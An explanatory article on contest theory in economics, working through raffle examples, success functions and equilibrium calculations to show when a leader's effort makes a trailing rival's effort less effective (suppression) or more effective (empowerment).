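# Does a leader's effort make the trailer's effort less or more effective? The sign of the cross-effect in contests

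## What the cross-effect between rivals' efforts is

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend effort or money that they cannot get back, each hoping to win a prize. *An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) treats election campaigns, lawsuits, wars, lobbying, patent races and sports leagues together because they share this structure. Contest theory is the branch of game theory that studies contests. Much of it builds on papers that Gordon Tullock published in 1967 and 1980 on the resources people spend fighting over monopolies and other privileges.

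The cross-effect is how a rival's effort changes the effect of a player's own effort on that player's chance of winning. When the player who has put in more effort adds still more, the next unit of effort by the player behind may improve that player's chance of winning by less than before, or by more. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call the first case suppression and the second empowerment. The standard models allow only suppression. Sorokin and Matros propose a model that allows both, in which the two cases lead to opposite predictions about how uncertainty affects effort and about when an organiser who wants more effort should disclose information.

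### A contest with two players

Take a raffle in which Ann and Ben are the only buyers. Ann holds 3 tickets and Ben holds 1, so Ann wins the hamper with chance 3/4. Write x for Ann's effort (here, tickets) and y for Ben's. The rule that turns the two efforts into Ann's chance of winning is the contest success function, P(x, y), and Ben's chance is whatever remains, 1 − P(x, y). In the raffle

P(x, y) = x / (x + y).

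Economists call this the lottery contest, or the Tullock contest. The general version raises each effort to a power r before taking shares. With r = 2, Ann's 3 tickets against Ben's 1 would give her a 9/10 chance of winning. Economists also use the formula for contests without tickets. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) opens with the example of two political parties whose chances of taking office equal their shares of total advertising.

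A player's payoff is the value of the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the cost of effort, which the player pays win or lose. Suppose a ticket costs £3 and the hamper is worth £48 to Ann and £16 to Ben. Ann's payoff is then 48 × P(x, y) − 3x, and Ben's is 16 × (1 − P(x, y)) − 3y. Ann may not know what the hamper is worth to Ben. A player's type is a private characteristic like this one, either the value the player places on the prize or the player's cost of effort. Sorokin and Matros note that with payoffs like these it makes no real difference which of the two is private, because a player's choice depends only on the ratio of cost to value.

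Effort is the input (tickets, hours, advertising slots), and spending is that input times its unit cost. The two can move in opposite directions, which follows from Corchón's formula for equilibrium efforts in a lottery contest with unequal costs. If the prize is worth 100 to both players and a unit of effort costs each of them 1, each supplies 25 units and spends 25. If one player's unit cost falls to 0.5, that player's effort rises to 44.4 units while their spending falls to 22.2.

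Marginal effectiveness is how much one more unit of a player's own effort raises that player's chance of winning. For Ann it is the slope of P in her own effort, written P_x. For Ben it is −P_y, with a minus sign because his effort lowers P, which is Ann's chance. In the raffle these slopes are

Ann: y / (x + y)²,  Ben: x / (x + y)².

With 3 tickets against 1, Ann's marginal effectiveness is 1/16 and Ben's is 3/16. A player maximizes their payoff by adding effort until the value of the prize times marginal effectiveness falls to the unit cost. The resulting effort is the player's best response to the rival's. For Ann, 48 × 1/16 = 3, and for Ben, 16 × 3/16 = 3. Both equal the price of a ticket, so 3 is Ann's best response to 1, and 1 is Ben's best response to 3. Neither gains by changing effort alone, so these efforts are a Nash equilibrium.

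Ann is the leader and Ben the trailer because her effort is higher at the moment of comparison, regardless of who moved first. Ann is also the favourite, which Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, defines as the player whose chance of winning exceeds one half, and Ben is the underdog. The leader is the favourite when both players turn effort into success in the same way, as ticket holders do, but otherwise need not be. Corchón discusses a contest whose rule multiplies each player's effort by a prior chance of winning. If the two players have the same costs and values, they supply equal effort and each wins with exactly the prior chance, so one can be a heavy favourite even though neither is the leader.

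### The cross-effect in the raffle

The cross-effect is the change in one player's marginal effectiveness when the other player's effort changes. In the example where Ann has 3 tickets and Ben has 1, Ben's marginal effectiveness falls from 3/16 (0.1875) to 4/25 (0.16) if Ann goes up to 4. The leader's extra effort has made the trailer's next ticket less effective, which is suppression.

If Ann goes back to 3 tickets and Ben goes from 1 to 2, Ann's marginal effectiveness rises from 1/16 (0.0625) to 2/25 (0.08), so the trailer's extra effort makes the leader's next ticket more effective.

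In the lottery contest, a player's marginal effectiveness is the rival's share of the tickets divided by the total number of tickets. An extra ticket for the rival raises both. The rival's larger share leaves more chance to win over, but the larger total makes each ticket count for less. When Ann goes from three tickets to four, Ben's marginal effectiveness falls from (3/4)/4 to (4/5)/5, because Ann already held most of the tickets and her share grows too little to offset the larger total. When Ben instead goes from one ticket to two, Ann's marginal effectiveness rises from (1/4)/4 to (2/5)/5, because his share grows by more than enough to offset it. At equal efforts the two effects cancel.

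In calculus the cross-effect is the cross-partial derivative P_xy, the rate at which P_x changes as y rises. For the lottery contest

P_xy = (x − y) / (x + y)³,

which is positive when Ann is ahead, negative when Ben is ahead and zero when they are level.

### Why the two effects have opposite signs

Whole tickets make the reason easy to see. The table gives Ann's chance of winning.

| | Ann holds 3 | Ann holds 4 |
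|---|---|---|
| Ben holds 1 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Ben holds 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 |

Ann's fourth ticket adds 0.050 to her chance of winning if Ben holds one ticket and 0.067 if he holds two. Ben's second ticket adds 0.150 to his chance if Ann holds three tickets and 0.133 if she holds four. So Ben's second ticket raises the gain from Ann's fourth by 1/60, and Ann's fourth ticket lowers the gain from Ben's second by 1/60. These changes are equal in size and opposite in sign because the two chances sum to one, so any gain for Ann is an equal loss for Ben.

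Ann's marginal effectiveness, P_x, changes with Ben's effort at the rate P_xy, and Ben's, −P_y, changes with Ann's effort at the rate −P_xy. At 3 tickets against 1, the two rates are 1/32 and −1/32. (The slopes quoted earlier changed by unequal amounts, 0.0275 and 0.0175, only because a whole ticket is a large step and the rate changes along the way.) Kirkegaard states the same identity, that the cross-partials of the two players' chances must sum to zero. It holds for any smooth success function if there are two players and one of them must win, so it doesn't cover contests that can end in a draw.

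The introduction to the paper by Sorokin and Matros contains a slip on this point. They ask whether more effort by the player ahead raises or lowers the marginal effectiveness of the player behind, then write that the mirror question, about the effect of the trailer's effort on the leader, "gives the same answer". Their own formulas a few pages later give the opposite answer, where one player's marginal effectiveness changes by P_xy and the other's by −P_xy. The effects are also opposite in their appendix's hiring example. A dominant firm trains newcomers whom smaller firms then poach, so its recruiting makes theirs more productive, while better offers from the smaller firms make its recruiting less productive. Either question still settles which kind of contest it is, but "more effective" in answer to one means "less effective" in answer to the other.

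The identity does not determine which player gets the positive sign. If the last cell of the table, Ann's chance when she holds 4 tickets and Ben holds 2, were 0.65 instead of 0.667 and the other three cells stayed the same, Ann's extra ticket would add 0.05 whatever Ben did, and Ben's would take 0.15 whatever Ann did. This is neutrality, where neither player's effort changes the other's marginal effectiveness. Corchón's survey includes a rule with this property, due to Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale, in which Ann's chance is one half plus a constant times the gap in efforts, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. If the last cell were 0.63, Ben's second ticket would take 0.15 from Ann when she held 3 and 0.17 when she held 4. The leader's extra effort would then make the trailer's effort more effective, which is empowerment. Ann's extra ticket would add 0.05 when Ben held one ticket and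 only 0.03 when he held two.

### Complements, substitutes and rank

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, coined the terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" for competing firms. Firms' actions are substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, lowers the marginal profit a rival gets from playing more aggressively too. They are complements if it raises that marginal profit. In a contest, efforts are complements for a player who wants to spend more when the rival's effort rises, and substitutes for a player who wants to spend less.

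In the raffle, Ben's tickets change neither what the hamper is worth to Ann nor what she pays for a ticket, so they can alter her best response only by changing her marginal effectiveness, which is the cross-effect. If Ben goes from 1 ticket to 2, Ann's best response rises from 3 to about 3.7, so for her the two efforts are complements. If Ann goes from 3 to 4, Ben's best response drops from 1 to about 0.6, so for him they are substitutes.

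Ann sees complements only while Ben holds fewer than 4 tickets. Her best response to y tickets is 4√y − y, which rises until Ben holds 4, when she also wants 4. After that it falls, so she wants only 3 against 9 tickets and none against 16. Corchón notes that a best response of this shape is neither increasing nor decreasing throughout, so general results for games in which every player's best response slopes one way do not apply.

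So "strategic complements" cannot describe a two-player contest as a whole, as it can a market in which each firm answers a rival's price cut with one of its own. If efforts are complements for one player, they are substitutes for the other, so the term cannot distinguish one institution from another. Sorokin and Matros give this as their reason for introducing new terms, which are defined by the players' rank. Under suppression, efforts are complements for the leader and substitutes for the trailer. Under empowerment, the reverse holds. If Ben overtakes Ann, they swap roles but the raffle remains suppressive.

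The sign of P_xy alone has a similar defect, since it flips when we swap the players' names. Multiplying P_xy by the effort gap fixes this. The product (x − y) × P_xy is positive under suppression and negative under empowerment, whichever player is called player one. In the lottery contest it equals (x − y)² / (x + y)³, which is positive whenever the efforts differ.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, sorted players into favourite and underdog to work out who would gain by committing to high effort in advance. Unlike suppression and empowerment, these older terms describe the players' rank and not the direction of the cross-effect, which has to be worked out separately.

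Two identical players may well choose the same effort in equilibrium, so that neither leads nor trails. Sorokin and Matros point out that the cross-effect still matters in this case, because each player has to consider what would happen if they did a little more or a little less than the other.

### Chance, effectiveness and cost

A rival's effort can change a player's chance of winning, the marginal effectiveness of the player's own effort, and the cost of that effort. The cross-effect is only the change in marginal effectiveness, but the other two changes are easy to mistake for it.

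In contest success functions, a rival's effort normally lowers a player's chance of winning. When Ann buys a fourth ticket against Ben's one, Ben's chance falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and it falls by just as much in the altered table, where Ann's effort is empowering. If Ben already holds two tickets in the altered table, Ann's fourth still cuts his chance from 0.40 to 0.37. Empowerment means that the leader's effort raises the return to the trailer's next ticket, but the trailer may still be worse off overall.

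Cost is the harder case, because a player has reason to do more both when cost falls and when effectiveness rises. Suppose Ann's purchases lowered the price of Ben's tickets from £3 to £2. With Ann at 3 tickets, Ben would now want about 1.9 instead of 1, although each ticket would affect his chances exactly as before. Someone who saw only that Ben bought more when Ann did might well mistakenly report empowerment.

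One of Sorokin and Matros's examples blurs this distinction. In a cycling race, the rider behind shelters in the leader's slipstream and, as they describe it, spends less energy to hold the pace. They count this as the leader raising the trailing rider's effectiveness. If effort means the pace a rider keeps up, the slipstream lowers the cost of that effort and need not change how a given pace affects the chance of winning. If effort means energy burned, the slipstream raises what a unit of effort achieves, and the effect belongs in the success function. Either choice is legitimate, and Corchón uses a similar relabelling to move differences between players out of the success function and into their costs. But the sign of a cross-effect is meaningful only once the unit of effort is fixed, and people can reasonably disagree about the right unit for a cycling race, or for a research laboratory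 that learns from a rival's published failures.

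## What general theorems say about the sign

Suppression also occurs in contests other than the raffle. Most applied work on contests with an element of chance uses a success function that compares efforts either by their ratio or by their difference. The ratio family is always suppressive, and the difference family nearly always is. Kirkegaard has since proved suppression for a much larger class of contests, which includes the usual versions of both families.

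### Rules based on the ratio of efforts

The general ratio form replaces each player's tickets with a weight f(x), where f can be any function that rises smoothly with effort. Economists call f the impact function. In the raffle f(x) = x, and in the Tullock contest f(x) = x^r. Ann's chance of winning is her share of the total weight:

P(x, y) = f(x) / (f(x) + f(y)).

Her marginal effectiveness is P_x = f′(x) f(y) / (f(x) + f(y))², where f′ is the slope of f. Differentiating again, this time in Ben's effort, gives

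P_xy = f′(x) f′(y) (f(x) − f(y)) / (f(x) + f(y))³.

Both slopes and the denominator are positive, so the cross-effect has the same sign as f(x) − f(y). Since f rises with effort, this is also the sign of x − y, whether f is steep or flat and whether or not returns to effort diminish. In the Tullock contest with 3 units of effort against 1, the cross-effect is about 0.005 for r = 0.5, 0.031 for r = 1 and 0.096 for r = 2. An economist who fits this formula to data can therefore find strong or weak suppression, but not empowerment, even if it exists. Sorokin and Matros describe the all-pay auction, in which the higher effort always wins, as the limit of the formula as r goes to infinity.

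If the players have different impact functions, the cross-effect has the same sign as the difference between their weights, f₁(x) − f₂(y), so it depends on who is the favourite. For example, if each of Ben's tickets counted four times, his 1 ticket would have a weight of 4 against 3 for Ann's 3 tickets, and he, not Ann, would see the two efforts as complements. The rule holds again if effort is counted in weighted tickets, because Ben is then the leader as well as the favourite.

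### Rules based on the difference between efforts

The difference form comes from a model of promotion contests that Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published in 1981. Each employee's result is effort plus luck, and the better result wins. Ann wins if Ben's luck beats hers by less than her lead in effort. If G(z) is the probability that his luck exceeds hers by less than z, then

P(x, y) = G(x − y).

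Let g be the slope of G, which is the probability density of the gap in luck. Ann's marginal effectiveness is g(x − y). Ben's is also g(x − y), an equality that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called possibly surprising. The reason is that one more unit of effort matters only if the finish would otherwise have been very close, and a close finish is equally close for both players. The cross-effect is

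P_xy = −g′(x − y).

The contest is suppressive if close finishes become less likely as the leader pulls away, and empowering if they become more likely. The total area under g is one, so g cannot keep rising forever. Sorokin and Matros conclude from this that no contest of this form can be empowering at every gap.

Near parity there is a stronger result. Suppose each player's luck is an independent draw from the same density h. A gap of z arises whenever one player draws some amount t and the other draws t + z, so

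g(z) = ∫ h(t) h(t + z) dt.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of such an integral is at most the product of the integrals of the two squares:

g(z)² ≤ ∫ h(t)² dt × ∫ h(t + z)² dt.

Shifting a curve sideways does not change the area under its square, so both integrals on the right equal g(0), and therefore g(z) ≤ g(0). Equality at a nonzero z would require h to be periodic with period z, which no probability density can be. So g is largest at zero, provided g(0) is finite. Empowerment near parity would require g to rise as a gap opens, so independent and identically distributed luck rules it out.

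It also rules out exact neutrality, which would require g to be flat around zero. Ewerhart and Serena (2023), in *On the (Im-)Possibility of Representing Probability Distributions...*, prove that no density on the interval from −1 to 1 with all its values between 1/3 and 2/3 can be the density of the difference between two such draws, so g cannot even be roughly flat. They found numerous economics papers that assume a uniform gap in luck, very few of which mention the problem. The Che–Gale rule, in which Ann's chance moves in proportion to the effort gap, has a uniform g and so needs some other justification.

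g peaks at zero, but Ewerhart and Serena show that it need not fall steadily from there. If the distribution of each player's luck is single-peaked, g is too, and the contest is suppressive at every gap. For an example where g rises again, suppose two salespeople each have an even chance of landing one big order worth 10 points, on top of small random variation. Half the time their luck is about equal, and otherwise one is about 10 points luckier. Close finishes are therefore likely when efforts are level, rare when the leader is 5 points ahead in effort, and fairly likely again at 10. As the lead grows from 5 to 10 points, the trailer's next unit of effort becomes more effective.

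The sign also depends on whether the two players' luck is independent. If a coin toss gives one side a 10-point advantage over the other, level players almost never finish close together, and a close finish is most likely when one player is 10 points ahead before the toss. So from an almost level contest up to a 10-point gap, the leader's effort makes the trailer's effort more effective.

### The hump-shaped best response

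The cross-effect also gives the slope of a player's best response. If V is the value of the prize to Ann and each unit of effort costs the same, her best response to Ben's effort y has slope

V P_xy / (−V P_xx).

The denominator is positive at any smooth maximum, because her marginal effectiveness must be falling there. Her best response therefore rises with Ben's effort while she is ahead, levels off where they are even, and falls once she is behind. This is why her best response in the raffle is hump-shaped, with its peak at 4 tickets each. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, state the general version for the ratio form when the impact function has no increasing returns. The peak comes where the two weights are equal, so each player has an even chance of winning.

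Suppression alone is not enough to produce a hump. Hirshleifer studied the rule P = 1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x))), which is both a difference form with S-shaped G and a ratio form with f(x) = exp(kx). Marginal effectiveness depends only on the gap, so with a constant unit cost a player always wants the same gap. The best response rises one for one with the rival's effort until the cost of keeping up exceeds the benefit, then drops straight to zero.

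Since both players' efforts have the same marginal effect on the probability of winning, two players who value the prize differently cannot both be choosing optimal efforts that are positive. In Hirshleifer's example, with k = 0.04 and prizes worth 400 and 100, the first player exerts 65.8 units of effort and the second exerts none, though the second still wins with probability 0.067. According to Hirshleifer, Dixit appears to have wrongly assumed that contests of this general kind always have an equilibrium with unequal positive efforts. Rising marginal costs can restore such an equilibrium. Kirkegaard deals with the problem by assuming that each player has a unique best response, which a sufficiently convex cost of effort guarantees.

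### Who gains by committing first

Dixit asked what happens if one player chooses effort first and the rival sees it. Starting from the simultaneous equilibrium, a small change in the first mover's effort has almost no direct effect on their own payoff, because they are already at their best response. But the change can also affect the rival's effort, and the first mover is always better off when the rival does less. So the first mover should change their effort in whichever direction makes the rival do less.

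The underdog sees the efforts as substitutes, so the favourite can discourage the underdog by doing more. The favourite sees them as complements, so the underdog can get the favourite to relax by doing less. Dixit therefore found that a favourite who moves first commits to more effort than in the simultaneous equilibrium, and an underdog who moves first commits to less.

The raffle shows how large the effect can be. The table uses the earlier values (£48 to Ann, £16 to Ben, £3 a ticket) and allows fractions of tickets.

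| Who moves first | Ann's tickets | Ben's tickets | Total spending | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 1 | £12 | £27 | £1 |
| Ann | 5.33 | 0 | £16 | £32 | £0 |
| Ben | 2.22 | 0.44 | £8 | £33.33 | £1.33 |

If Ann goes first, she buys just enough tickets that even one isn't worth its price to Ben. If Ben goes first, he buys less than half as many as when they choose at the same time, Ann also buys fewer, and both are better off. Baik and Shogren (1992), in a comment on Dixit's paper, concluded that social cost, the total the rivals spend, is higher when the favourite moves first and lower when the underdog does.

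Suppose that, before the contest, each player decides whether to act early or late. In the raffle, Ben should act early whatever Ann does, since he gets £1 instead of nothing if she is early and £1.33 instead of £1 if she is late. Knowing this, Ann prefers to wait, because following Ben is worth £33.33 to her and moving with him only £27. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, report that Baik and Shogren, and independently Wolfgang Leininger in 1993, proved that when players are unevenly matched, the underdog always moves first, and no other order makes either player better off without hurting the other.

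The argument depends on a prize of fixed value. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi let effort reduce the prize, just as fighting over territory may damage it. A rival's effort then lowers both a player's chance of winning and the value of the prize, which changes the players' incentives. They may choose to move at the same time, and if one moves first, it can be the favourite.

The advantage of committing also depends on the second mover seeing the first move at no cost. Morgan and Várdy showed that even a tiny cost of looking removes this advantage in a ratio-form contest, and they have also studied the fragility of commitment in experiments. Ben can work out Ann's best plan for himself, so he won't pay to see it, and if he isn't looking, Ann has no reason to change her effort from what she would choose if they moved simultaneously. The advantage survives small observation costs if Ben can see Ann's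 result, as a long jumper sees a rival's distance, because the result includes luck that he could not have predicted. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that the advantage can also return when the second mover can choose how accurate a signal to buy. A favourite who moves first can then gain by randomizing, which gives the rival a reason to buy information.

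Between two evenly matched players the cross-effect is zero, so a small change in one player's effort does not move the other's. For ratio-form contests whose impact function has no increasing returns, Possajennikov (2008) proved in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* that a large change does not help the player who commits to it either, but that commitment does raise a player's payoff when there are more than two identical players. The lottery formula shows why. With several players and total effort S, a rival's effort changes the marginal effectiveness of a player with effort x at the rate (2x − S) / S³, which is negative when that player holds less than half the tickets. Among three equal players, more effort by one therefore makes the others' effort less effective, so whoever moves first can discourage the rest by doing more. Dixit similarly showed that, with many players, any player who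 can commit will overcommit if nobody is an odds-on favourite.

### One condition behind both families

Dixit thought that little could be said about the cross-effect in general and studied only particular formulas. Kirkegaard found a condition that covers them. In the model, each player's performance is an independent random draw, more effort makes good draws more likely, and the best performance wins. Lazear and Rosen's tournament fits this model, with performance equal to effort plus luck.

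The raffle does too. Suppose each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, and a player's performance is the highest number on their tickets. Every ticket is equally likely to carry the highest number overall, so Ann's chance of winning is her share of the tickets.

The key condition, "no upward crossing", comes from work by Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels on how employers should design pay. Suppose a player has to clear a fixed bar instead of beating a rival, and consider how much a little more effort raises the chance of clearing it. If the bar is low, someone who already works hard will probably clear it anyway, so they gain much less from extra effort than someone who does little. The condition requires the hard worker's gain, divided by the other's, to rise as the bar rises.

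In the raffle with numbered tickets, suppose one player holds 3 tickets and another holds 1. At a bar of 0.5, a little more effort raises the first player's chance of clearing the bar only 25% as much as it raises the second player's. At a bar of 0.9 the figure is 81%, so the condition holds.

In a contest the rival's performance is the bar. Let F(q | e) be the chance that a player with effort e performs no better than q, and let m(q | e) be the density of performance at q. Ann wins if she performs at some level q and Ben falls short of it, so

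P(x, y) = ∫ F(q | y) m(q | x) dq.

F_e and m_e are the derivatives of F and m with respect to effort. Ann's cross-effect is ∫ F_e(q | y) m_e(q | x) dq, and Ben's is the same expression with x and y exchanged.

The ratio m_e / F_e is the proportional rate at which the gain from extra effort changes as the bar rises. The strict version of the no-upward-crossing condition makes this ratio larger for a player who is working harder. If Ann's effort is the higher, it follows that at every q

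F_e(q | y) m_e(q | x) > F_e(q | x) m_e(q | y).

More effort makes a poor result less likely, so F_e is negative for both players and cross-multiplying preserves the direction of the inequality. Summing over all q shows that Ann's cross-effect is larger than Ben's. The two must sum to zero, so hers is positive and his is negative. Efforts are therefore complements for the leader and substitutes for the trailer, which is suppression.

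Kirkegaard calls a contest log-supermodular if it meets this condition and a standard one under which a better performance is always a sign of more effort. The result holds for all such contests when the two players have homogeneous technologies, meaning that effort may be cheaper or more productive for one player than for the other, but only in the way that a ticket might count double. Chade and Swinkels reported that every distribution they knew to be in common use in economics satisfied the no-upward-crossing condition. When performance is effort plus luck, the condition requires the logarithm of the luck density to be concave, which excludes luck with very heavy tails. Even without the condition, single-peaked luck is enough for suppression in that case, by the argument about g.

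### How a mismatch changes effort

Kirkegaard derives three effects of a mismatch from the hump. The first, which he calls the individual discouragement effect, is that a player works hardest against an equal, because the best response peaks at an even chance of winning. (This effect, unlike the theorem, requires that each player could, with enough effort, match any performance the other can produce.) Ann, who values the hamper at £48, buys 4 tickets against a rival who values it equally. She buys 3 against Ben, who values it at £16, and also 3 against someone who values it at £144 and buys 9. She buys fewer against Ben because she needs fewer to stay ahead, and fewer against the stronger rival because catching up is too expensive.

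When the underdog becomes weaker, both players exert less effort, which Kirkegaard calls the collective discouragement effect. If the hamper's value to Ben falls from £16 to £12, he cuts his purchase from 1 ticket to 0.64, and Ann, for whom the two purchases are complements, cuts hers from 3 to 2.56.

When the favourite becomes stronger, the gap between the two contestants' efforts widens. This is the collective disparity effect. If the hamper's value to Ann rises from £48 to £80, she buys 3.7 tickets instead of 3, Ben buys 0.74 instead of 1, and her chance of winning rises from 75% to 83%.

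These effects suggest that an organiser who wants a closer result can reduce what the favourite stands to gain, while one who wants more effort from both players should offer the underdog a bonus for winning. Kirkegaard finds no general rule for whether a mismatch lowers total effort.

### Players with different kinds of luck

The theorem assumes that effort moves both players along the same scale of performance, from weaker to stronger, though one may start higher or be unable to rise as far. If one player is erratic and the other steady, they share no such scale, and the favourite may no longer be the one for whom efforts are complements.

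Suppose Ben's result always equals his effort, while Ann's is her effort plus luck that averages zero but is lopsided. Her luck is usually slightly negative, never below −1, and occasionally large and positive. If it follows an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero and she leads by 0.5, she is the favourite, with a 0.61 probability of winning. If she extends her lead to 0.6, Ben's marginal effectiveness rises from 0.61 to 0.67, which is empowerment. This happens because her luck is most likely to be close to −1, so as her lead approaches one unit, more contests become close finishes where Ben's effort matters. If Ben leads instead, the same contest is suppressive.

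Kirkegaard shows that best responses in log-supermodular contests still have a single peak when technologies differ, but the peak need not occur where both players have an even chance of winning. He recovers Dixit's pattern in contests he calls ordered, where one player has a technology that is both more productive and more responsive to effort, and values the prize at least as highly. That player works at least as hard and becomes the favourite, and for that player the efforts are strategic complements. The collective effects still hold in ordered contests, but the individual one does not, so giving both players an even chance generally no longer maximises their effort.

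### Neutral and empowering exceptions

Players with identical technologies can also escape suppression if the no-upward-crossing condition holds only weakly or fails. Kirkegaard (2023), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, studies a borderline case. Imagine two firms that each hire a subcontractor, who may be good or bad. Effort spent searching raises the probability of finding a good one, and the firm with the better work wins. Suppose a good subcontractor beats a bad one with probability w, and two of the same quality are equally likely to win. If the firms find good ones with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first wins with probability

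1/2 + (w − 1/2)(p₁ − p₂).

If a firm's rival has a bad subcontractor, replacing the firm's own bad subcontractor with a good one raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to w. If the rival has a good one, the same change raises it from 1 − w to 1/2. The gain is w − 1/2 either way, so the two probabilities never multiply each other and the cross-effect is exactly zero. Each firm therefore has one best effort whatever the other does, and neither gains by committing first. This result is specific to two players. With three or more, Kirkegaard finds that each player sees the others' efforts as substitutes.

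For a case where the condition fails outright, Kirkegaard takes a distribution that Chade and Swinkels constructed as a counterexample. It defines performance for efforts between 0 and 0.48. Compared with a player who does nothing, a player already at 0.48 who adds a little effort gains up to 8% more against the lowest bars and up to 8% less against the highest. Extra effort by the hard worker is relatively better at preventing poor results than at producing excellent ones, which is the opposite of the standard condition. With two such players,

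P(x, y) = 1/2 + (x − y)/3 − (x²y − xy²)/90,

so P_xy = −(x − y)/45. This is negative whenever the first player leads, and the contest is empowering. It is a special case of the cubic model that Sorokin and Matros propose, where the strength of the cross-effect is a free parameter.

In this example, if Ben makes no effort and Ann raises hers from zero to the maximum of 0.48, his marginal effectiveness rises from 0.3333 to 0.3359, or less than 1%. In the raffle, Ann's fourth ticket alone cuts Ben's marginal effectiveness by about 15%. So the example proves that empowerment is possible with identical players and independent luck, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect in practice.

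The predictions about commitment reverse. Efforts are now strategic complements for the underdog and substitutes for the favourite, so a favourite who moves first lowers the rival's effort by doing less, and an underdog who moves first does so by doing more. Suppose the prize is worth 2.4 to one player and 1.2 to the other, and the cost is the square of effort. The simultaneous efforts are about 0.398 and 0.200. The favourite's best commitment is roughly 0.001 below 0.398, and the underdog's is roughly 0.001 above 0.200. The order of moves that Baik and Shogren predicted also reverses. The favourite prefers to lead because an underdog who led would commit to more effort, and the underdog prefers to follow because a favourite who leads commits to less.

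## A model in which the cross-effect can take either sign

Kirkegaard's empowering example has a fixed and very weak cross-effect. Sorokin and Matros propose a success function in which a single number sets both the sign and the strength. If Ann's effort is x and Ben's is y, Ann wins with probability

P(x, y) = 1/2 + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy).

Equal efforts give each player an even chance, and swapping the efforts swaps the chances.

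### What a, b and c do

Ann's marginal effectiveness is

P_x = c − 2bx + a(2xy − y²).

The constant c is the effectiveness of her first unit of effort when Ben does nothing, and b determines how quickly her returns diminish. In her payoff b contributes −bx², so it affects her choices just as a rising marginal cost of effort would. Only the last term involves both efforts, and differentiating it in y gives the cross-effect:

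P_xy = 2a(x − y).

The contest is suppressive if a is positive, empowering if a is negative, and neutral if a is zero. Kirkegaard's example is the case c = 1/3, b = 0 and a = −1/90, and the Che–Gale rule is the case a = b = 0. Sorokin and Matros assume that b and c are positive.

Suppose b = c = 1 and Ben trails with an effort of 0.2. When Ann's effort is 0.4, Ben's marginal effectiveness is 0.600 for any a, because the terms in a cancel when her effort is double his. If Ann raises her effort to 0.5, Ben's marginal effectiveness falls to 0.575 when a = 0.5 and rises to 0.625 when a = −0.5. His chance of winning falls in both cases.

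A polynomial win probability P needs at least degree three to have a cross-effect. Swapping the efforts x and y swaps the players' chances of winning, so P − 1/2 changes sign. It is therefore zero whenever x = y, so it has the factor x − y, and the other factor must stay the same under the swap. If P has degree two, the other factor has degree one and must be a constant plus a multiple of x + y. Multiplying out gives c(x − y) − b(x² − y²), which has no term containing both efforts.

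At degree three the multiplier can include xy. The general formula also allows a multiple of x³ − y³, which Sorokin and Matros leave out. Their result about total effort depends on this omission, although they argue that the term changes only a player's own returns and that they can omit it "at no substantive cost".

### Equilibrium when both players know the costs

The prize is worth 1 to each player, and a unit of effort costs each of them θ, which both know. (The paper also solves the model for players who know only their own cost.) Ann adds effort until P_x = θ.

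With b = c = 1 and θ = 0.5, her best response to an idle Ben is 0.25 for any a. If a = 0.5, it rises to 0.268 when Ben also supplies 0.268, then falls back to 0.25 when he supplies 0.5, the same hump shape as in the raffle. If a = −0.5, it instead falls to 0.236 when Ben supplies 0.236, then climbs again, so a player who has fallen behind responds to more effort from the leader by increasing her own.

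In a symmetric equilibrium x = y, and the condition P_x = θ becomes

ax² − 2bx + c − θ = 0.

The solution that maximises each player's payoff is

x* = (b − √(b² − a(c − θ))) / a,

or (c − θ)/2b when a = 0. The other root is either negative or a point where the player's payoff is at a minimum. Sorokin and Matros prove that the formula has no other equilibrium as long as the square root is real, which means a ≤ b²/(c − θ). Beyond that point the players randomise. The table keeps b = c = 1 and θ = 0.5.

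| a | Kind of contest | Equilibrium effort of each player |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Empowering | 0.236 |
| 0 | Neutral | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | Suppressive | 0.268 |
| 1 | Suppressive | 0.293 |
| 2 | Suppressive | 0.500 |
| 4 | Suppressive | 0.250 on average, randomised |

With two players and a unit cost of 0.5, each effort figure equals the share of the prize that the players together spend. At the peak they spend half of it. The peak always occurs at a = b²/(c − θ), where each player's effort is (c − θ)/b, twice the neutral level.

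The paper's explanation is that stronger suppression makes a lead more valuable to secure, so both players work harder, until suppression is so strong that they start to randomise and average effort falls. On this account, an institution that moderately favours whoever is ahead wastes the most effort, more than under either empowerment or extreme suppression.

### Why evenly matched players start to randomise

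When a = 4 and both players exert effort x, the marginal effectiveness of effort is 1 − 2x + 4x². Its minimum is 0.75, at x = 0.25, which exceeds the marginal cost of 0.5. So at any tie, both players want to raise their effort slightly.

Ann and Ben cannot settle at unequal efforts either. Ann's best response is 0.38 when Ben's effort is 0.1 and 0.85 when it is 0.2. Once his effort exceeds b/a = 0.25, her payoff curves upward in her own effort, so she does best by either exerting enough effort to be certain of winning or exerting none. Sorokin and Matros show that at any unequal pair of efforts satisfying both players' first-order conditions, at least one player's payoff is at a minimum, not a maximum.

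If Ben randomises, Ann's expected payoff depends only on the mean m of his effort and the mean s of its square:

(am − b)x² + (c − θ − as)x + a constant.

Ann is willing to randomise only if several efforts give her the same payoff, so both brackets must be zero, which gives m = b/a and s = (c − θ)/a. At a = 4 the mean and standard deviation are both 0.25. The simplest strategy with these moments is to choose 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Against a rival who plays this way, efforts of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 all give an expected payoff of 0.375. At a = 8 a player can choose 0 with probability 3/4 and 0.5 with probability 1/4, which lowers the mean to 0.125.

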